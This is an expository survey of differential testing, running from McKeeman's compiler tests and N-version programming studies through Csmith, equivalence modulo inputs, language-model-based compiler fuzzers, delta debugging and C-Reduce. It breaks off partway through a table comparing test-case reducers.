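# Differential testing from compilers to deep learning systems

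## What differential testing is and what it assumes

Differential testing finds faults in software by giving the same input to two or more systems that should agree and investigating any differences in their outputs. Engineers have used it for decades on compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, and now also use it on the libraries that run neural networks and on successive versions of language models. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so a computer can run an enormous number of tests and involve a person only when outputs differ. However, a difference may be harmless, and agreement doesn't prove that the outputs are correct. Compiler testers have found ways to manage these problems, but both are much harder to handle in free-form text, where two quite different answers can both be good.

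### The oracle problem

Suppose a programmer has written a function that computes sines and wants to test it on an angle of 1,000,000 radians. Running the function is easier than judging the result, because hardly anybody knows that the sine is about −0.35, and working it out by hand means repeating the program's steps with more chances of error. Testers call whatever tells them whether an output is correct an *oracle*, and the lack of one is the *oracle problem*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues gathered 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and concluded that the problem holds back test automation as a whole. Researchers had made great progress on generating inputs but much less on checking outputs.

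The programmer can also find a sine function that somebody else wrote and run both on the same input. If one returns −0.35 and the other 0.62, at least one of them is wrong, and the programmer has learnt this without knowing the correct value. Since the early 1980s, testers have called such a second program a *pseudo-oracle*. It is written independently for the same task, and its output stands in for the unknown correct answer. It is only "pseudo" because it can be wrong too, so agreement between the two programs does not prove that the result is correct.

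### McKeeman's compiler tests at Digital

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) gave the method its standard description, drawing on several years of testing C compilers at Digital, a large American computer maker. McKeeman presented the method as a trade-off that uses many computer cycles to save the human effort of designing tests and judging their results.

One program generated random C programs and ran each through several compilers. Another collected the results and kept those that fell into four categories: the compiler under test crashed, it never finished, only some of the compiled versions ended abnormally, or all of them ran to the end but printed different things. A compiler crash is always a bug, so it needed no comparison. A person had to decide whether each of the other results was a bug.

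Generating good inputs took most of the skill. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. McKeeman's team therefore worked through seven levels of input quality, from random characters through grammatically correct programs to programs that compile, run and print enough output to reveal a difference between compilers. For the middle levels they used a stochastic grammar, a set of rules for forming C programs with a probability attached to each rule. The generator uses these probabilities to choose rules at random.

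The team also had to deal with false positives, which are disagreements that don't come from a compiler bug. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as shifting an integer by more places than it has bits, and compilers may handle them in any way. For every difference, the team regenerated the same test with each arithmetic operator replaced by a function that first checked for such violations, and discarded the test if a check failed. Rounding also caused differences that the team did not care about, so the generated programs printed fractions to only a few digits.

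The system exposed new compiler bugs every day that Digital used it, though most were in compilers other than Digital's. One expression, which evaluates to 1 if 1 is true and to 1 divided by 0 otherwise, crashed several compilers even though the division should never happen. The developers were not especially pleased. A team with a long backlog of bugs does not want more reports, and McKeeman advised using the method on software that already has few known errors.

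### Five conditions

McKeeman's precautions suggest what has to hold before a disagreement points to a fault. There are five conditions, and they can fail separately.

The systems must have a *shared specification*, a single description of what they are all supposed to do. For C compilers this is the published standard, but it can be much less formal. Systems with different specifications can disagree even when neither is broken. For example, a calculator set to degrees and another set to radians will disagree on nearly every sine.

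The systems being compared should be *deterministic*, meaning that each always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, two runs of one system can disagree, and a difference between two systems may come only from this variation. Testers can measure the variation by running the same system repeatedly on the same input and comparing the outputs.

Differential testing requires test inputs for which the specification defines a single correct result. Without this, two compilers can follow the same standard exactly and still disagree. This can happen with a program that shifts a 32-bit integer by 40 places, because the standard leaves the behaviour undefined.

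The comparator, the rule that decides whether two outputs count as the same, has to be *sound*, meaning that it treats outputs as the same exactly when the specification does. An exact text match is too strict because it reports 0.5 and 0.50 as a disagreement, while a tolerance of 0.1 is too loose if it accepts a sine that is off by 0.05. Barr and colleagues use "soundness" more narrowly, for an oracle that never accepts a wrong output, and "completeness" for one that never rejects a right output. They point out that an oracle cannot in general have both, so testers need a comparator that comes as close as possible to each.

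Finally, the systems' *errors should not be correlated*, meaning that different systems should seldom make the same mistake on the same input. If the other four assumptions hold, a disagreement shows that at least one system is wrong even when errors are correlated, because each input has only one right result. Correlation matters when the systems agree, since they may all be wrong in the same way. It also matters when a tester runs three or more systems and blames whichever one disagrees with the majority. If two of three systems share a mistake, the tester blames the one that was right.

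### Rounding and sampling

Determinism and a sound comparator are both harder to achieve when the software is a neural network, partly because of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Computers usually store fractions in binary with a fixed number of digits, 53 of them in the common double-precision format. The number 0.1 has no finite binary form, just as a third has no finite decimal one, so the machine stores the nearest value it can. It also rounds after every addition. As a result the order of additions changes the answer:

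- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6

Two correct runs of the same neural network can give different outputs. A network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and the *backend*, the lower-level library or hardware that carries them out, chooses their order. One backend may add a column of numbers from top to bottom, while another splits it among many processors and adds up the partial sums. Because of rounding, their outputs will differ in the last digits, so the tester can't use exact match as a comparator and must pick a tolerance. Some backends let the order depend on which processor finishes first, so even a single backend can give different outputs on repeated runs.

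Language models add a source of variation that their designers put there on purpose. Such a model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the *temperature*, a number that the user or the provider sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. This is *sampling*. Take two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the first has a probability of about 73%, at 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 only 62%. Low temperatures favour the leading candidate and high ones even out the odds. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero,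 the software by convention simply takes the token with the highest score.

A language model run at an ordinary temperature will word its answer to the same question differently from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed removes the variation that comes from random sampling, but rounding can still change the output. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks higher, and all the tokens after it may then differ.

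### Do independent programs make independent mistakes?

The evidence on correlated errors began with *N-version programming*, a scheme for making software reliable in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. As a shortcut for testing, some advocates therefore proposed running two versions on many cases and accepting whatever they agreed on.

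Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the task with one another. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests, generated separately for each program to avoid weeding out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 true-or-false outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program.

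Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed.

How many such coincidences should chance produce? If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, the probability that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

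P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

The probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, that gives about 127 such inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was ten times as high, and Knight and Leveson put the gap at about 100 standard deviations.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification asked for the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a line. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

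How much shared failures hinder a tester depends on how many programs are compared. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so comparing all 27 would have flagged every failure that the gold program revealed. Comparing only two is worse, because a shared failure stays hidden whenever both programs produce the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from short programs (327 to 1,004 lines) that students wrote for a single problem. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it fails.

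Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents based on language models. They asked for 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs they counted 429 coincident failures, where about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The failures usually came from a geometry error in many of the programs, which computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

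Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average and a majority of three failed 131 times, though unrelated failures would have given a much larger improvement. One of the smaller clusters of failures involved an angle that the specification allowed programs to measure either directly or through its complement. The two methods are equal in exact arithmetic, but under the experiment's rounding tolerance they gave opposite verdicts in very close cases. The study counted these as program failures, but it is hard to call the programs wrong when an unclear specification and an awkward comparator together caused the disagreement. The developers of Csmith, a generator of random C programs, had to consider whether compilers share errors, and researchers have since found shared errors among language models answering the same questions.

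### Two implementations, or two versions of one program

In practice, a tester often has an old and a new version of the same program rather than separate implementations of one specification. McKeeman already saw that differential testing could be used here. A company that retires an old compiler wants the new one to behave the same way, and a comparison flags every result that has changed, whether or not it is correct.

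Comparing two versions of the same program changes what a disagreement means. Two separate compilers should agree on every valid program, but a new version usually exists because somebody wanted it to behave differently somewhere. The shared specification is then the old behavior except for the intended changes, which are seldom written in a form that a comparator could use. The comparator therefore usually cannot tell intended differences from accidental ones. Errors are also highly correlated because the versions share most of their code, and a fault that survives from the old version into the new one produces no disagreement.

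Engineers at Google use the method this way on a large scale. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) draws on survey responses from 117 engineers on 110 teams, interviews with five experienced users, and the logs of 2,104 differential tests. A typical test runs a *base* version that the team trusts and a modified version on the same data, often a sample from the live service, and compares their outputs. For the base, about 70% of the teams used a version that was in production or that they had marked as good. The teams used these tests to supplement ordinary ones. Engineers valued them for revealing side effects in parts of a system that they had not changed and did not know well, where they could not have specified the expected output. In the survey, 58% rated the tests at 8 or more out of 10 for usefulness, a better reception than McKeeman got from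 his developers. However, only about 19% of those invited replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

Sixty-six respondents complained that the tests were slow, and around 50 that they were flaky, meaning that the result changed from run to run for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a dependence on outside data. Differences were also common, though the paper's text and table disagree on whether 59.8% or 33.3% of the 282,423 logged runs ended with one. Teams then spend most of their effort telling intended differences from accidental ones. One engineer noted that the tests assume no change and always need a human to evaluate the results, and others complained of false positives whenever somebody adds a feature. A large intended change can also hide a small accidental one, because every output differs and nobody reads them all. When one team ran the identical program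 as both the base and modified version, the test reported a significant regression.

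## Csmith: random C programs run through several compilers

McKeeman's team checked a test program for undefined behaviour only after compilers had disagreed on it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator that builds these checks into every program from the start. As in McKeeman's system, a script runs each program through several compilers and compares the outputs of the compiled programs. Over three years, the group at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and also had *wrong-code bugs*, or *miscompilations*, in which the compiled program runs but computes the wrong result.

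### Growing a program from a grammar

Csmith began as a copy of a 1,600-line generator and grew to 40,000 lines, mostly because keeping random programs valid is difficult. It first generates struct types, which group variables together, and then writes a single function piece by piece. At each point, a table gives the probability of every construct the grammar allows there, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call. Csmith draws one at random, and draws again if a filter rejects it because it makes no sense there, such as a "continue" statement outside a loop.

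Many constructs need a variable or function, and Csmith either picks an existing one or creates a new one. If it creates a function, it pauses work on the current function until the new one is written. It generates nested constructs by the same steps, so the program is finished when the first function is.

Csmith keeps a new fragment only if it passes a set of safety checks. If a check fails, Csmith discards the fragment, rolls back its records and tries something else.

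Finally, it adds a main routine that calls the first function, combines the final values of the global variables into one number, a *checksum*, and prints it. If a miscompilation changes any of those values, the checksum will almost certainly change too. Csmith leaves pointers out of the checksum because they hold memory addresses, which correct compilers may assign differently. The 2011 version also generated no floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could not cause differences. The comparator can therefore check for an exact match.

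The developers tuned the generator's 80 probabilities by hand to get a balanced mix of operations. They mainly wanted to find bugs in the *middle end*, the compiler stages that rewrite an intermediate form of the program to make it faster. Csmith therefore does not generate variations that disappear before those stages, such as extra parentheses.

### Why each program must have one meaning

The 1999 C standard, C99, lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour. For unspecified behaviour, a compiler may choose among several options and doesn't have to choose consistently. For example, it may evaluate a function's arguments in any order. If a program's output depends on either kind of behaviour, the program can print different checksums when compiled by two correct compilers.

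Compilers use undefined behaviour to make programs faster. Adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Yang and colleagues found that versions of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, simplified (x+1) > x to "true" but computed the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. The C standard permits both results, even though they contradict each other.

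Csmith never generates code with some of these hazards. For example, its functions never call themselves, so they can't recurse forever. For arithmetic it uses *wrappers*, checking functions like those that McKeeman's team put in place of operators. These were hard to write correctly, and several published libraries for safe arithmetic turned out to execute undefined behaviour during their own checks. Csmith keeps array positions in range with the remainder operator, whose result is always less than the array's length.

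Csmith handles pointers with *static analysis*, which works out facts about a program without running it. A pointer to a function's local variable becomes invalid once the function returns, and C has no portable way to detect this while the program runs. Csmith therefore tracks where each pointer might point, and never generates code that follows a pointer that may be invalid. It uses the same information to work out which memory each expression may read or write. If it generates `p + func()` and finds that `func` may change `p`, the sum could depend on which side the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and generates something else.

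In a loop, a new line can make earlier lines unsafe after Csmith has accepted them. For example, the first line may store a value through a pointer, which is safe until a later line sets the pointer to null and the loop repeats. Csmith checks each new line as if the loop ran only once, then analyses the whole loop when it is complete. If it finds a problem, it deletes lines from the end until the loop is safe. This was about three times as fast as running the full analysis before adding each line.

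The developers did not require every program to finish, because this would have forced loops into very regular shapes. About 10% of the programs apparently run forever, and a time limit stops them.

### The vote, and who may take part

With three or more compilers, the group could take a majority vote on the outputs and suspect the compilers in the minority. They treated the vote as a heuristic and checked the failing programs by hand.

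One bug that Csmith found fits in three lines:

- signed char x = 1;
- unsigned char y = 255;
- return x > y;

A char is a small integer, usually of eight bits. C converts both values to ordinary integers before comparing them, so the comparison is 1 > 255 and the result should be 0, for false. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1. The compiler probably treated y as signed, because the eight bits that represent 255 in an unsigned char represent −1 in a signed one, and 1 is greater than −1. It made this error at every optimization level, so comparing its optimized and unoptimized output would not have revealed the bug. The standard GCC release that Ubuntu had heavily modified gave the right answer.

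Some pairs of C compilers can't be compared, because both can be correct and still give different results for the same program. Besides undefined and unspecified behaviour, C99 has 114 kinds of *implementation-defined* behaviour, where the choice is left to each compiler. The most important is the width of integers. Adding 1 to 65,535 in an unsigned integer gives 0 on a machine with 16-bit integers and 65,536 on one with 32-bit integers, and both results are correct. Yang and colleagues believed that no generator could produce realistic C programs that print the same result under every such choice.

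They therefore compared compilers only within groups that make the same choices. In practice there were roughly three groups, which differed in the sizes of C's ordinary integer type, int, and its longer one, long. These have 32 and 64 bits on most 64-bit desktop machines, 32 bits each on older desktop and many embedded processors, and 16 and 32 bits on some very small processors. Within a group, the shared specification is the C standard plus these choices.

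### What three years of testing found

The group reported bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a new release until the bug is fixed. Developers fixed most of the reported bugs, and application programmers independently ran into at least eight of the wrong-code bugs. The group estimated the cost, including salaries, machines and overheads, at less than $1,000 per bug.

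Commercial compilers failed within a few hours of testing, but their makers did not welcome bug reports from people who weren't customers. The Csmith group then concentrated on GCC and LLVM, partly because testing goes best when developers fix bugs quickly. Quick fixes help because a common bug can hide a rare one if it makes many of the same test programs fail.

Of the 281 bugs in those two compilers, 186 were crashes. The other 95 were wrong-code bugs, and finding them required comparing the compilers' outputs because Csmith can't determine what its programs should print.

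The most common cause was a faulty safety check before an optimization. For instance, LLVM could simplify "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b" whenever a is less than b. It wrongly did this for a = 0 and b = −3 because it compared them as unsigned numbers, in which −3 becomes 4,294,967,293. The simplified program then gave the wrong answer for x = 0.

To see whether compilers were improving, the group ran one million random programs through ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC, each at five optimization levels. This took 20 machines about a week and a half. Crashes became at least a thousand times rarer over the versions covered, though not steadily. LLVM's rate of wrong results rose from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 7.5% in version 2.4, then fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Some of the improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so the compilers may have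 improved less on other code.

Larger programs were better tests, up to a point. The group tested each range of program sizes for 24 hours and counted distinct compiler crashes. Programs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (words and symbols), averaging 81 kilobytes of source code, triggered the most. Longer programs combine more features and require fewer compiler startups for the same amount of code, but beyond this size Csmith and the compilers slowed down disproportionately.

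Csmith found 86 distinct crashes in a week-long comparison with four other generators, each running on one processor. The next best, an earlier generator from the same line of work, found 33, and McKeeman's found 9.

Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's existing test suite raised line coverage, the share of the compiler's own source lines that run during testing, only from 75.13% to 75.58%. The gain for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, was even smaller. Yet Csmith found bugs that those suites had missed. The group's best guess was that coverage is too shallow a measure, since it records whether a line ran but not the combination of values and earlier steps that led to it.

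Unlike the other compilers tested, the C compiler CompCert has mathematical proofs that most of its translation steps are correct. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in it, but in parts that the proofs didn't cover. For example, one version compiled −1 <= (1 && x) to return false, although the comparison is always true because (1 && x) is 0 or 1. After several reports like this, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the compiler. Two other bugs occurred because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits.

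None of the bugs in CompCert were in the middle end, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. This is strong evidence that the proofs are effective, though CompCert supports less of C and performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM.

The rule that every program must have one meaning also works outside C. Christopher Lidbury adapted Csmith to OpenCL, a language for programming graphics processors, and the tool found more than 50 compiler bugs, mostly in commercial products. His supervisor recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that there were no false alarms.

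### Do compilers share mistakes?

In Yang and colleagues' tests with Csmith, the majority result was never wrong, and no two unrelated compilers ever produced the same wrong checksum, whereas some of Knight and Leveson's student programs did share mistakes. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that most compiler bugs are in code that works on the compiler's intermediate form of the program. Each compiler has its own intermediate form, so the mistakes programmers make with one don't carry over to another.

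Csmith's developers conceded that they would not notice if all the compilers under test printed the same wrong result. This probably did not happen often. If compilers regularly shared mistakes, two of the four would sometimes have made the same one and split the vote evenly, and the developers found no split that was hard to interpret. Regehr, one of the developers, also assumes in *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* that few programs are miscompiled by more than one compiler.

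However, the observation applies only to bugs that Csmith can trigger, and Csmith generates only common features of C. Different teams are more likely to misread the same obscure rule of the standard than to make the same mistake in an optimization, and Csmith's developers say it is poor at testing obscure rules.

### Equivalence modulo inputs

Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that Csmith had apparently reached saturation on the GCC and LLVM of the time, finding few new bugs while other techniques still found many. They conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, and that the compiler may still contain many more bugs.

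One of the other techniques needs only a single compiler. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), start from a program that already works and change it in a way that cannot affect its output on a chosen input. Two programs P and Q are *equivalent modulo inputs* for a set of inputs I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

P and Q may behave differently on any input outside I. If a compiler's versions of P and Q give different outputs for some input in I, the compiler has miscompiled at least one of them.

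To produce such programs, their tool, Orion, compiles the original without optimization, runs it on the chosen input, and records the output and which lines ran. It then deletes random statements from the lines that did not run. The new program must print the same thing on that input, so Orion compiles it at several optimization levels and reports a bug if any version's output differs. Deleting code that never runs can't introduce undefined behaviour on that input, so one valid program gives many valid variants, about eight in practice. Orion is about 1,500 lines of code.

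Deleting code that never runs can expose a bug because the compiler doesn't know which input the program will get. It must analyse all the code, and what it finds in the unexecuted parts affects how it treats the rest. One of the tests was a small program from GCC's test suite with a function that checks ten values and aborts if any is wrong. None was wrong, so the abort instructions never ran, and Orion deleted some of them.

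The function had been too big for Clang to *inline*, or copy into the place that calls it, but now it was small enough. After inlining, one optimization combined the loads of a three-byte structure into a single four-byte load. Another detected that this load read past the end of the structure, took it for undefined behaviour, and removed the instructions that set the structure's values. The original program had passed on every compiler.

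In eleven months Le and colleagues filed 195 reports against GCC and LLVM. By March 2014 developers had confirmed 147 of them as distinct bugs and fixed 110. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run very slowly. The programs had not exposed any compiler bugs before Orion changed them.

Of the 195 reports, 191 came from variants of Csmith programs, so the method extended Csmith more than it replaced it. Regehr points out in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* that random programs contain a lot of code that never runs, which turned out to be an advantage. The Csmith programs that Orion used averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 did not run.

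Regehr also disputed the claim by Le and colleagues that most bugs reported using Csmith were crashes because Csmith is hard to aim at a compiler's optimizer. He said the Utah group reported only one wrong-code bug at a time to avoid duplicates, and developers fixed those more slowly than crashes. He asked whether a fixed amount of computer time would find more bugs with Csmith alone or with both methods, and noted that nobody had run the experiment. Any such test would favour the newer method, because developers had already fixed the bugs that Csmith finds easily.

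Testing a compiler against itself is a less independent check than comparing it with other compilers. Orion takes its reference output from the same compiler with optimization turned off, so it can miss an error that occurs at every optimization level and affects all the variants alike. It could have missed the Ubuntu bug for this reason.

Sun, Le and Su, in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016), later extended the approach from code that never runs to code that does. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) uses another form of self-comparison for Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs. Its tool, SolSmith, compares code from the compiler's old and new code generators, and optimized code with unoptimized code. Like Csmith, it generates only programs with a single interpretation.

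### Programs written by language models

Language models can write C programs that look much more like human code than Csmith's do, but those programs may be invalid. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, report that only about 37% of the C programs from Fuzz4All, an earlier tool that uses a language model, were valid. An invalid program can reveal a crash but not a miscompilation, since there is no correct output to compare with, and Fuzz4All had found no miscompilations in C compilers. Models are also slow. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2025) found that Csmith on an ordinary processor produced nearly a hundred times as many programs as models running locally on an expensive graphics processor, and all of Csmith's programs compiled.

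Ni and Li's tool, LegoFuzz, uses the language model only in its first step, to turn functions from 146 open-source projects into small self-contained ones. It runs each function on random inputs, discards the cases where checking tools detect undefined behaviour, and records the values of the expressions inside. A conventional program then combines the functions. For example, if an expression equals 1 and a function returns 2 for a certain input, the program can replace the expression with a call to the function on that input, minus 1. The resulting test program prints a checksum, as Csmith's programs do. LegoFuzz found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations.

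*FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not look for wrong-code bugs, so that it can search more widely for crashes. It uses a model to extract descriptions of troublesome code from 18,158 past GCC bugs and then write new programs that combine them. In 72 hours it found 122 bugs, and developers confirmed 106 of them. Only about 40% of its programs were valid, and some of the features it combines, such as reading past the end of an array, are undefined behaviour. Neither problem matters when the tester is only looking for compiler crashes. In a separate 24-hour comparison, FeatureFuzz found 167 distinct crashes and LegoFuzz found none, but the comparison did not count miscompilations.

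Csmith can also test compilers written by AI models. Regehr (2026) examined a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude, which had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs in an early test. He used a second generator, YARPGen, to find the bugs and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix them. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 Csmith programs produced no miscompilations. Most of the bugs were basic misreadings of C's rules, and he doesn't think his group ever found bugs of that kind in GCC. Codex went badly wrong once, on a test program that contained undefined behaviour.

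Models can also look for bugs without running any tests. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, first had models write a fuzzer, a program that generates random tests, for Nvidia's low-level compiler. In three days it found 40 miscompiled programs, though some probably shared a cause. He then had groups of 50 Claude agents read LLVM's source code and report anything that looked wrong. In the part for AMD's graphics processors, they reported a possible bug every four minutes, when his fuzzer needed hours to find a new one.

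The agents' reports were less serious on average than the fuzzer's. They were also less reliable, because the agents rely on judgement and are sometimes wrong, while each fuzzer bug comes with a program that anyone can run. Running the agents also cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. But the 30 or so reports that Lebar had examined included a bug that could silently corrupt data when several parts of a program share memory, and he thought a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding it.

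## Reducing, deduplicating and ranking failures: C-Reduce and its successors

Yang and colleagues knew how often each compiler version gave wrong results, but not how many bugs were responsible, because they had no automatic way to trace a failing program to its bug. LLVM 2.4's 7.5% error rate, for example, could have come from one bug or dozens.

An overnight run of a fuzzer may produce hundreds or thousands of failing programs. Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013), in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, found that some bugs came up thousands of times more often than others. Many of the common ones may also be known already. In November 2012, GCC's database held 2,403 open bugs of at least normal severity, with a median age of more than two years. Chen and colleagues knew of several industrial compiler developers who stopped using Csmith while it was still finding bugs, because sorting through the output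 took too much time.

The programs are also long, and no compiler developer will read 81 kilobytes of random code to find the few lines that trigger the bug. Testers therefore first shrink each failing program, which is called *reduction*, and then look for the ones that fail for different reasons.

### Delta debugging

People often look for the cause of a crash by deleting parts of a file and checking whether the crash still happens. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, turned this into a general algorithm, *delta debugging*. It needs a failing input divided into pieces, such as lines, and an automatic test for the failure. In outline, it works like this:

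1. Try deleting each large chunk of the input in turn, starting with halves.
2. If the shorter input still fails, keep it and continue from there. If not, put the chunk back.
3. When no chunk of this size can go, halve the chunk size and try again.
4. Stop when the chunks are single pieces and none of them can go.

Suppose a compiler crashes only on programs that declare both a char variable and a long variable. The failing program has eight lines, each declaring one variable. Line 3 declares the char, line 6 declares the long, and the other six declare ordinary integers. The algorithm runs these tests:

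| Test | Lines deleted | Lines left | Still crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 3 | 1–2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | yes |
| 4 | 5–6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | no |
| 5 | 7–8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes |
| 6 | 3–4 | 5, 6 | no |
| 7 | 5–6 | 3, 4 | no |
| 8 | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | no |
| 9 | 4 | 3, 5, 6 | yes |
| 10 | 5 | 3, 6 | yes |
| 11 | 6 | 3 | no |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | no |

The first two tests don't reduce the input because the two lines that cause the failure are in different halves. The algorithm can start deleting lines once the chunks are small enough for one to contain neither of them. After test 3, it skips deleting lines 3 and 4 because that would leave lines 5 to 8, which test 1 already tried. It finds the answer in 12 tests, although eight lines have 256 possible subsets.

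Zeller calls such a result *1-minimal*. A failing input c is 1-minimal if

test(c without δ) ≠ fail for every single piece δ of c.

Being 1-minimal is weaker than being the smallest input that fails. To find the smallest one, a tester would have to try every shorter input, and the number of these grows exponentially with length. A 1-minimal input can be much larger, because two pieces may only be removable together. For example, if a C program contains a useless loop, deleting only the line that opens it or only the brace that closes it leaves a program that doesn't compile.

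In a case study in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of HTML. Zeller's prototype cut these to three actions and one line in 139 test runs. The method works without any information about what the failing program does or what the test checks. Tratt demonstrates this in *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* (2026) with a small script that cuts a whole dictionary file down to the word "antidisestablishmentarianism".

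### C-Reduce

Delta debugging works less well on C programs. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that existing tools stopped reducing programs while they were still too large, and often produced programs with undefined behaviour. The paper's tool, C-Reduce, deals with both problems.

C-Reduce replaces the single operation of deleting a chunk with more than 50 transformations. Each one scans the program for places where it can make a change. After every change, C-Reduce runs a user-supplied test that checks that the program still triggers the bug and, where necessary, that it is valid. If the program passes, C-Reduce keeps the change; otherwise it undoes the change and moves on to the next place. It repeats all the transformations until a whole round changes nothing.

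Some of C-Reduce's transformations are small, such as replacing a number with 0 or a+b with a. One deletes groups of lines, as delta debugging does. About 30 are more like the steps in a compiler. They can remove a parameter from a function and from every call to it at once, or inline a small function. Inlining temporarily makes the program longer, but it may allow C-Reduce to delete the original function afterwards. Delta debugging cannot do this because it never accepts a longer program.

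C-Reduce reformats the program between other steps and tests the result, because reformatting alone sometimes makes a compiler bug disappear.

The most serious difficulty was keeping the programs valid. Suppose a program declares x, sets it to 2 and returns x + 1. It returns 3 when built with a correct compiler and something else when built with a faulty one. If the reducer deletes the line that sets x, the results still differ, so the deletion appears to preserve the bug. But reading a variable that has no value is undefined behaviour, and GCC and Clang return different results for this program on a common Linux system, even without optimization. The difference is no longer evidence of the bug, and the reducer is likely to keep producing invalid programs because each later version starts from this one.

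Regehr and colleagues therefore check programs in stages. An ordinary compiler quickly rejects those that don't compile or that trigger reliable warnings. The rest go to one or both of two slower tools, KCC and Frama-C, which effectively run the program while checking for violations of C's rules. Without these two tools, 12 of 41 reduced programs contained undefined behaviour. The group thought developers would start ignoring anyone who sent them that many bad reports. Programs that crash the compiler need less checking, since developers usually fix a crash even when the program that causes it is invalid.

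KCC and Frama-C sometimes disagreed. By treating this as differential testing, the group found a few bugs in the tools. Other disagreements came from cases where the C standard is unclear, and even experts could not always settle them.

To compare reducers, the group used 98 Csmith programs that triggered bugs in five families of compilers. Berkeley delta was the version of delta debugging that compiler developers used most. Seq-Reduce and Fast-Reduce were two more of the group's own tools, and they work only on Csmith programs. Seq-Reduce randomly changes the sequence of choices from which Csmith builds the program, so every variant is valid. Fast-Reduce runs the program to see which parts matter. These are the median sizes in bytes, with Frama-C checking the wrong-code programs from Berkeley delta and C-Reduce:

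| | 41 wrong-code bugs | 57 crash bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 55,727 | 84,345 |
| Seq-Reduce | 11,097 | 19,211 |
| Berkeley delta | 6,559 | 8,509 |
| Fast-Reduce | 2,990 | 23,291 |
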